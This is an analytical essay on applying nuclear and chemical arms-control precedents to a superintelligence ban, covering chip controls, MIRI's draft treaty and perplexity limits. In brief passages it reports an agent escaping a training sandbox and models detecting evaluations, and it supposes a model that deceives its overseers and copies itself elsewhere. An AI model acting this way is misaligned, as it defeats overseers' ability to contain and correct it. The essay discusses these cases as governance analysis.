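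Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have already taken large numbers of restricted ones to China, and Chinese firms will probably learn to make their own. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. Miotti argues that a ban could be enforced because the chip industry is concentrated, so the dispute is partly over how long that concentration will last. Horowitz and Kahn also describe nuclear controls as an export cartel, whose members share a technology among themselves and keep it from others. Under a general ban on superintelligence, the leading countries would have to stop developing it too, and most advanced chips are already in places they control.

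Their third objection is that even one crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually, so there is no obvious place to draw a line. They accept that a breakthrough in superintelligence might also have a sudden effect, by giving its creator a lasting lead, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Supporters of a ban expect such a breakthrough. The disagreement is mostly about forecasts of AI, so more study of nuclear treaties will not resolve it.

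Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA is a surprising choice for critics of early control, because an American company needs its permission to test a new drug on people and again to sell it.

Their point about general use is the hardest for Hernández to answer, because the reply to one objection weakens the reply to another. If nobody knows where the danger begins, caution favours a low limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would prohibit training runs larger than about a hundredth of the size of the largest in 2025. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model on the scale of the leading ones, even for medicine or science. Such a strict ban would leave most beneficial AI intact only if we count just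 the AI that already exists. A higher limit would preserve more of the benefits but leave less time to respond, as a 60 per cent limit on uranium enrichment would.

Chemical arms control avoids much of this difficulty through the general purpose criterion, which allows a waterworks to use chlorine but forbids an army to use it as a weapon. People who want to ban superintelligence cannot offer companies a similar exception for peaceful uses, because they think superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its owner intended.

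## Computing power as the controlled material

If a ban on superintelligence cannot depend on what a company intends, inspectors need something to count. Under most proposals they would count computer chips, which many proposals describe as AI's equivalent of fissile material. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that proposals to control AI's inputs concentrate on the chip supply chain. Chips are an appealing target because, unlike algorithms, they are physical objects that a customs officer can seize. But people compare chips to uranium for different purposes, and some of those purposes require a much closer likeness than others.

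### Who makes the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", to keep them away from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence for each sale, and chips could report their location and shut down if moved to an unauthorised country. These controls would not stop the United States or China. The paper expects great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looked likely to give its owner dominance.

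Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a "pause button" that would temporarily stop everyone's largest training runs. Their proposed tools include chips that halt after a set number of operations, a world registry of chips, and production quotas like those the US government sets for controlled medicines.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which it thinks could take decades. This aim leaves the least room for failure. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons, and most people still count the NPT as a success because dozens of other countries did not. MIRI's ban would fail if a single hidden project succeeded. A chip control that lets a few chips through could therefore satisfy Hendrycks and his co-authors but be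 useless to MIRI.

### How chips do on the five tests

The 1946 report on uranium suggested five tests of a good control point: it should be necessary, scarce, visible, measurable and hard to replace.

Today's AI methods require chips, and developers train every leading model on thousands of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. They compare the effect of the amount of compute on an AI's ability to the effect of the amount of fissile material on a bomb's yield. An important difference is that fissile material does not explode at all below a certain mass, while a developer with half the compute still gets a model that is somewhat weaker. Compute has no natural minimum, so regulators have to pick one.

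Production of AI chips is more concentrated than uranium mining ever was. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate production of the special memory the processors need. Nvidia supplied about 65 per cent of the computing capacity that the main chip sellers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and China's Huawei about 3 per cent, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*.

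Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The total had passed 15 million "H100-equivalents", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. This unit for comparing different chips is based on an Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision MIRI uses for its definition. Everyone else therefore still held more than four million H100-equivalents.

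Scarcity only helps if a seller can keep chips from a particular buyer, and many chips have reached China despite American controls. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' trade figures, as the OPCW does for Schedule 2 chemicals. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000. That matches the low end of MIRI's estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. In September, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* that the trade was continuing.

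Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad, because computing power, unlike uranium, can be used over the internet without taking delivery. Singapore-based Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026.

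This record is a poor guide to how a treaty would work if China joined it, because Beijing would then have a reason to catch smugglers. But it shows how many chips can disappear before anyone starts counting. A million missing chips would be about 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Chips are easier for outsiders to detect when many are in one place. An H100 draws 700 watts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents drew more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs its own high-voltage lines, which show up on satellite photographs. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

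Training compute is easy to define and, in principle, to measure, and some governments have based rules on it. The European Union places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The United States had a reporting rule from October 2023 to January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that no government has an independent way to check them. Meters built into the chips might provide one, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide use.

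Chips do worst on the fifth test because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with fewer of them. The pace of these improvements largely determines how long a limit on compute can last.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would be the strictest of these schemes. A coalition led by the United States and China would sort training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
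| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Before starting a run in the middle band, the developer must report all its code and data and the expected FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The coalition's technical staff can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. They can also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

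The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and published weights cannot be recalled. A group that starts with one of these models is in a similar position to a state that starts with enriched uranium.

The chip rules exist to enforce the training rules. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, had fast connections between them, or worked together over a network. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups, using sales records, tax and customs powers, interviews, and rewards for owners who come forward. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would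 have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed. This would prevent an old trick from nuclear accounting, in which an operator overstates how much material a plant has thrown away.

The same system would cover new chips from the factory onwards. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The coalition could also cap world production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

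For each article, MIRI lists similar earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and START I of 1991 set limits below what countries already had. The first made navies scrap dozens of large warships, and the second made the United States and the Soviet Union each retire more than 4,000 warheads. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh the trucks that came out. For chip exports, MIRI points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to communist countries. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the numerical limits of the 2025 draft.

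Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a member state of an AI treaty. MIRI proposes to solve this by copying a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT either, but IAEA inspectors work there under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

The naval and missile treaties are weaker precedents than they look, because they covered finished weapons that a few governments owned and nobody else wanted. Even under those easier conditions, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which MIRI also mentions, is closer in that it restricted products that private companies sold worldwide. But those manufacturers could switch to substitutes, while MIRI's draft would deny companies the product they are trying to make.

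The draft improves on the chemical and nuclear treaties by allowing faster changes. If delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could immediately lower a limit for thirty days. To last longer, the change would need approval from both the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 22 years before its members agreed to list the Novichok agents.

### Sixteen chips for a week

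MIRI chose its limit of 16 chips to fit its limits on training. An H100 can do about 2×10^15 operations a second at the low precision that developers use for much of their training. If a group keeps 16 of them busy half the time, the total is:

16 × 2×10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6×10^16 operations a second

At that rate the chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or about a week, so a small laboratory could do unmonitored training up to the lower limit. It would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. But it could reach the 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, which makes that limit much more tempting to break.

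The same arithmetic works for larger groups of chips. The last column gives MIRI's view of how easily governments could find them.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 32 years | may be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | unclear |
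| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months | probably easy |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | easy |

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP. Repeating one in secret within a few months would take around 10,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. With 2025's algorithms, chip controls would therefore work quite well against a secret attempt to match the best models. They would work much less well against a run of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 hidden chips could finish in twelve days.

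### How better algorithms wear the limits down

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold every year. Proposals for limiting compute often start from this figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

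At that rate, the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of 100 in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 ≈ 100. A result that takes a banned run of 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22 FLOP, which a developer could run on 16 chips in a week without approval. If progress continued at this pace after 2025, a run at the prohibition line of 10^24 FLOP could match a 10^26 FLOP run from 2025, and so the best models of that year, by about the end of 2029.

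The margin is even smaller at the low end. MIRI set its ban threshold slightly below the 3×10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, partly to leave room for better algorithms. An average year of algorithmic progress uses up that room.

Other estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from three to sixty. The hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at twofold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold, and a little over one year at sixtyfold. The change can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, with a sevenfold saving, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

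*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower erosion under a treaty. It traces most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs grow, so much of the apparent algorithmic progress may be a result of developers spending more on compute each year. If a treaty froze the size of runs, the efficiency gains might shrink too. This supports a cap, but it rests on extrapolation from small experiments, and negotiators could hardly rely on it.

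The amount of material needed for a nuclear weapon has fallen slowly. The IAEA has kept its significant quantities at the same level since the 1970s. The United States has said that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a bomb, only a third less than the Nagasaki design used half a century earlier. If the significant quantity for uranium-235 fell as fast as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, it would drop from 25 kg to about 300 grams in four years, and the IAEA would have to rewrite its whole system.

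MIRI accepts that the limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink threefold a year to keep pace with gains in training efficiency. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. An H100 is between three and ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would reach home computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. MIRI doubts that anybody could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. It therefore wants to ban research that makes training more efficient, which is a much more intrusive rule than any limit on chips.

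As hardware gets cheaper, more laboratories and small firms would also own enough chips to fall under the rules, even if nobody lowered the limit. The price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the 16 chips that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about a third as much in 2029.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that officials lower the limit whenever a model matches an older one on a broad set of capability tests with less compute. Officials could do this only after someone had trained the more efficient model. A large safety margin would help, such as the hundredfold gap between MIRI's limit and the biggest models.

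### Reuse and ordinary customers

A bomb uses up plutonium, so an accountant can look for missing kilograms, but a training run uses up no chips. An inspector who found every chip in a data centre in both January and December would still not know what the chips had computed in between. In principle, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, if linked, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 50 seconds. Compute is closer to the separative work of an enrichment plant than to the uranium inside it, so inspectors have to watch how operators use the machines. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can wipe from a plant's walls, whereas a chip carries no such trace of the models it has trained.

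Most of those chips also have lawful uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half of them to serve customers and half for research. The company can switch chips between the two uses by changing the software. A state, by contrast, must put a power station's fuel through a separate enrichment or reprocessing plant to turn it into bomb material.

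MIRI would let people go on using existing models, because the agreement would lose much of its appeal if it switched them off. It says inspectors could enforce the distinction between using and training models with slow network cables, since training needs chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. But training and use are already becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model make many attempts at a task and then strengthen whatever worked. These attempts take up much of the computing and look very much like ordinary use. MIRI's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so the problem is detecting it.

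Developers can also improve results without any training by letting a model work longer on each problem, which a limit on training compute does not restrict. MIRI acknowledges that this could weaken its plan, but argues that the models existing in August 2025 were not obviously strong enough for their everyday use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Each stronger model released since then makes that assumption harder to rely on, and under the draft any model that already existed could stay in use.

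Dividing the work among many sites is another way around the chip rules. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked as well as one large site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds for Schedule 2 factories have the same weakness. Until recently, slow connections between sites would have made this impractical. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers trained models across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication and got comparable results, as Al Ramiah and colleagues report. MIRI's draft forbids splitting up chips to avoid the rules, but enforcing that would still require someone to detect the small sites.

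The existing stock of AI chips is a harder problem than any the 1946 consultants faced, because the United States then had nearly all the bomb material in the world. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. An error of 1 per cent in an inventory of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Small percentage errors are also a problem in accounting for plutonium at the Rokkasho plant, but it is the only plant of that size in a country without nuclear weapons.

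Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock large enough for a bomb would still be large enough a century later. AI chips usually last only a few years. A secret stock of chips would gradually fail or become outdated, and its owner could not easily replace it if inspectors controlled the factories. A lasting ban on new production would therefore be more effective against chips than against plutonium, provided that better algorithms do not make the old chips useful again first.

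### Breakout when the chips stay where they are

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted a breakout time of at least a year, and got it by removing centrifuges and enriched uranium. MIRI's agreement would leave the chips running in their data centres, so a state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold in three hours and could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in twelve days.

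A developer that exceeds the compute limit could still need many training runs and a good deal of research to build superintelligence. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so a government cannot tell whether it has two months or two years to respond.

MIRI concedes that a breakout might be quick. Destroying the chips and closing the factories would prevent this, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI rejects this option because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because it thinks governments can track chips well enough without it. It expects strong verification and a willingness to act to be sufficient. Gathering the chips into a few known places also makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to destroy.

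The draft is meant to fix the weakness North Korea exploited when it left the NPT with its fuel rods still in the country. A withdrawing state would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Members could use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against any state, member or not, that prepared to build superintelligence. MIRI also mentions switches that would let the United States and China turn off each other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

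Data centres are better targets than the tunnels where Iran stores enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building one on the surface and could push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the bombing of June 2025 because a state can move a few hundred kilograms to another tunnel. A state could not move 100,000 working chips and their power supply overnight, though it could hide a thousand chips beforehand.

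MIRI's plan depends even more than nuclear safeguards do on governments' willingness to act, because it could give them far less warning than they had with North Korea. The two countries with the most computing power would also run the agreement, and both have nuclear weapons. If either broke out of the agreement, the other would have to decide within days whether to attack the violator's data centres.

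## AI capabilities as a list of controlled items

Limits on computing power go out of date because they measure what goes into a model. A limit on what the model can do might last longer, since an AI system that can do AI research by itself is just as worrying even if it took a hundredth of the usual compute to train. Hernández made this case in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*. To put her proposal into practice, officials would need something like the chemical schedules: a list of abilities, a definition of each that two testers would apply the same way, and a rule for each entry.

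### Which abilities people want to control

Proposals tend to name the same four capabilities. The first is automating AI research, which means doing the work of the people who build AI systems, from choosing experiments to writing and running the code. The second is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. The third is acquiring resources such as money, accounts or computing power, which worries people mainly when a system can do it on a growing scale. The fourth is systematic deception, which means consistently misleading people, especially those who oversee the system. Hernández suggested the last three, and MIRI worries most about the first.

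Only automated research is a precursor in the way enrichment is, because it could help somebody build superintelligence. The other three abilities would make a system hard to stop once it misbehaved but would not help much with building anything, so a ban on them is closer to a ban on the dangerous product at an early stage. A company could in principle reach superintelligence with human researchers and a system that had never copied itself.

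### How companies and governments use thresholds

AI companies already set capability thresholds in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself without people. One sign would be producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

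These definitions are less exact than they look. Testers could disagree about how much a mid-career engineer helps, and a company would learn that it had sped up fivefold only after several months at that pace.

Google DeepMind has a capability level for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. It also has levels for a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight, and these come close to a threshold for deception. These policies treat self-replication less strictly. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed it as a subject for research, with no threshold. Anthropic set a threshold for it in 2023, but in October 2024 replaced that with a checkpoint that only triggers more testing.

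Anthropic applied a capability threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological or similar weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The IAEA's board can likewise act when inspectors cannot verify a state's accounts.

But a company can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

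Legislators have mostly left the thresholds to the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law does not set the thresholds itself. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That threshold rises as models improve, so it covers the leading models at any given time but sets no fixed limit on capabilities.

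In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as transparency measures and argues for going further. Under his company's proposal, a qualified third party would test any model above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block the model's release. Amodei compares this to aircraft licensing, but he expects that the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules.

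Blocking release would do little to control automated research, because the developer benefits from that ability before any customer does. Loss of control can also happen before release. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had earlier suggested an international version of such a threshold in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They proposed a body like the IAEA for projects above some level of capability or resources, and did not want its standards applied to technology far below that level.

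### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an illustration and nobody has proposed it. Like the chemical schedules, it sorts entries by danger and by legitimate demand.

| | Abilities | Legitimate demand | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Copying itself to other computers and staying active there; deceiving its overseers | Little or none | Prohibited, except in small supervised experiments on defences |
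| Tier 2 | Doing AI research without human direction; acquiring money or computing power on a large scale | Strong, from a few companies | Licence, outside tests and continuous monitoring |
| Tier 3 | Writing and running software for hours at a time; persuading people; planning laboratory work | Very wide | Declaration above a set number of users |

Automated research is the hardest entry to assign to a tier. As with phosgene, the argument for leniency is that industry relies on it. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. But automated research is also the ability that supporters of a ban fear most. Tier 2 is a compromise that those supporters would find too lenient and the companies too strict.

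A protein-structure model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It belongs in no tier because it cannot write a program, send a message or open an account, and an official could establish this without testing, from the kinds of input it takes and output it produces. A related model that designs new proteins might help somebody make a toxin, and the schedule would need another entry for that, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention needed one for the Novichok agents.

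A coding agent is a language model with permission to edit files and run programs. It clearly falls in Tier 3. It may also fall in Tier 2, because much of AI research is programming, such as repairing training programs. Whether it reaches Tier 1 depends partly on its permissions. An agent with the passwords to a cloud account and access to its own weights could start another copy of itself with a few commands, but the same agent could not do so inside a locked test environment. An official would therefore have to classify the model together with its permissions, which a customer can change in a minute.

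A frontier general model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, falls in every tier. The same model can write software, help run AI experiments and mislead the person in charge. A chemical factory can stop making a Schedule 1 chemical and continue to make plastics, but developers have no reliable way to remove one ability from a model without affecting the others. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, but anybody who has the weights can usually undo this with a little further training. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have had the same weakness.

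If the strictest entry governs the whole model, the schedule amounts to a ban on general models above a certain level, which is roughly what MIRI wants to achieve by restricting compute. If officials instead license the model and restrict only its uses, they are back to judging each user's purpose. Sorting by capability works for narrow systems, but few people are worried about those.

### A ban by purpose

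The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, which judges a chemical by its holder's intended use, would also work for AI where the danger comes from the user. A list of prohibited software would have had to ban the drug-discovery model that produced toxic molecules in 2022, while a rule about purpose could permit the model and prohibit using it to search for poisons. Officials could also check whether a system's abilities fit its owner's stated purpose, much as an inspector compares a plant's chemical stocks with its orders. A parcel company does not need a model that can design viruses to answer customers' questions, but it will probably use one anyway because general models are so cheap to rent.

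The criterion fails when the danger is the system's own behaviour. Suppose a drug company trains a general model to look for medicines, and the model learns to deceive its overseers and copies itself to another firm's computers. Everyone involved had a permitted purpose. Industrial accidents raise the same difficulty for the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Convention did not yet exist, but it would not have applied, because making pesticides is a permitted purpose. Governments regulate such plants through industrial safety law instead. Amodei's comparison with aircraft belongs to that tradition, since aviation regulators check whether an aeroplane is safe and are little concerned with why anyone is flying it.

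In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply something like a purpose rule to AI developers. They want to restrict how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable, so they have to define which work counts. The simplest definition would count all work, but they would exempt some safety research, some product development and access for outsiders, so that companies can put the remaining compute to good use. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore anything that needs little compute. They also want the definition to hold when companies relabel their work.

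This is a sensible way to slow deliberate progress, and it avoids the question of what a model can do. It would not catch an ability that nobody was trying to develop.

### Finding out what a model can do

AI models often gain abilities their developers did not plan. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had not set out to train it for that, and the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A chemist usually knows which substance a process will make before the plant starts up. An AI developer knows that a larger or better training run will improve the model, but has to test it afterwards to learn which particular abilities have improved.

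A capability test comes late, because by the time a model fails one, its weights exist and somebody could steal them or run them in secret. Companies try to allow for this by testing often and acting before a model reaches the level that worries them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment whenever a model had used four times the effective compute of the last one assessed (effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power). This leaves some margin if abilities grow smoothly, but much less if they arrive in jumps.

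A fixed test score also becomes less useful as a threshold as models improve. In 2025 the campaign group PauseAI proposed a ban on training any model with more than 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP, or with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU. GPT-4 had scored 86.4 per cent on this test, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, in March 2023. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of a model that scored over 88 per cent, and the leading models passed 90 per cent the same year. Scores cannot rise much further because several per cent of the questions contain errors. The best models of 2026 score only a few points higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, although some of them have solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. A threshold of 86 per cent would now cover many ordinary models and could not separate them from the most powerful ones.

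Replacing MMLU with a harder test would postpone the problem by a year or two. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can also detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure that does not depend on exam questions. His paper *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) includes OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. A token is a word or part of a word, and the better the model predicts, the lower its perplexity.

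Suppose two models read the sentence "Water boils at 100" one token at a time. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the token that came next.

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| boils | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| at | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All four multiplied together | 0.010 | 0.065 |

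For N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

With four tokens, Model A's perplexity is 0.010^(−1/4), or about 3.2, and Model B's is about 2.0. Model A's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is 1.15 for Model A and 0.68 for Model B.

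Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured log-perplexity on computer code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Major results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model that began the mathematics results.

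In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to loosen them as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the post gives no figure for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaches.

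Perplexity has advantages over the other yardsticks. A better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity just as extra computing power does, so algorithmic progress would not weaken a perplexity limit as it does a FLOP limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee making a similar point. Perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). And engineers can watch it fall during a training run, so a company could stop before it crossed the limit, which a test of the finished model does not allow.

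A model's prediction error does not show where to set a limit, because nobody can calculate from it how much work remains before superintelligence, whereas engineers can calculate from the level of enrichment how much work remains before a bomb. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. Prediction error also has a floor, because no model can perfectly predict a stranger's name or the result of a coin toss, and nobody knows how close today's models are to it.

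### Objections to a perplexity limit

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He too had called for shared measures of progress, and he published Anthropic's perplexity curve in return. But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

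The Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was less capable. Mowshowitz found the same pattern over a longer period, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart.

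Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as ability at the frontier of such models. If the leading companies progressed at the same relative rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a cap, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 months. Ivanov doubts that the figure would carry over, because a company under a cap would put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

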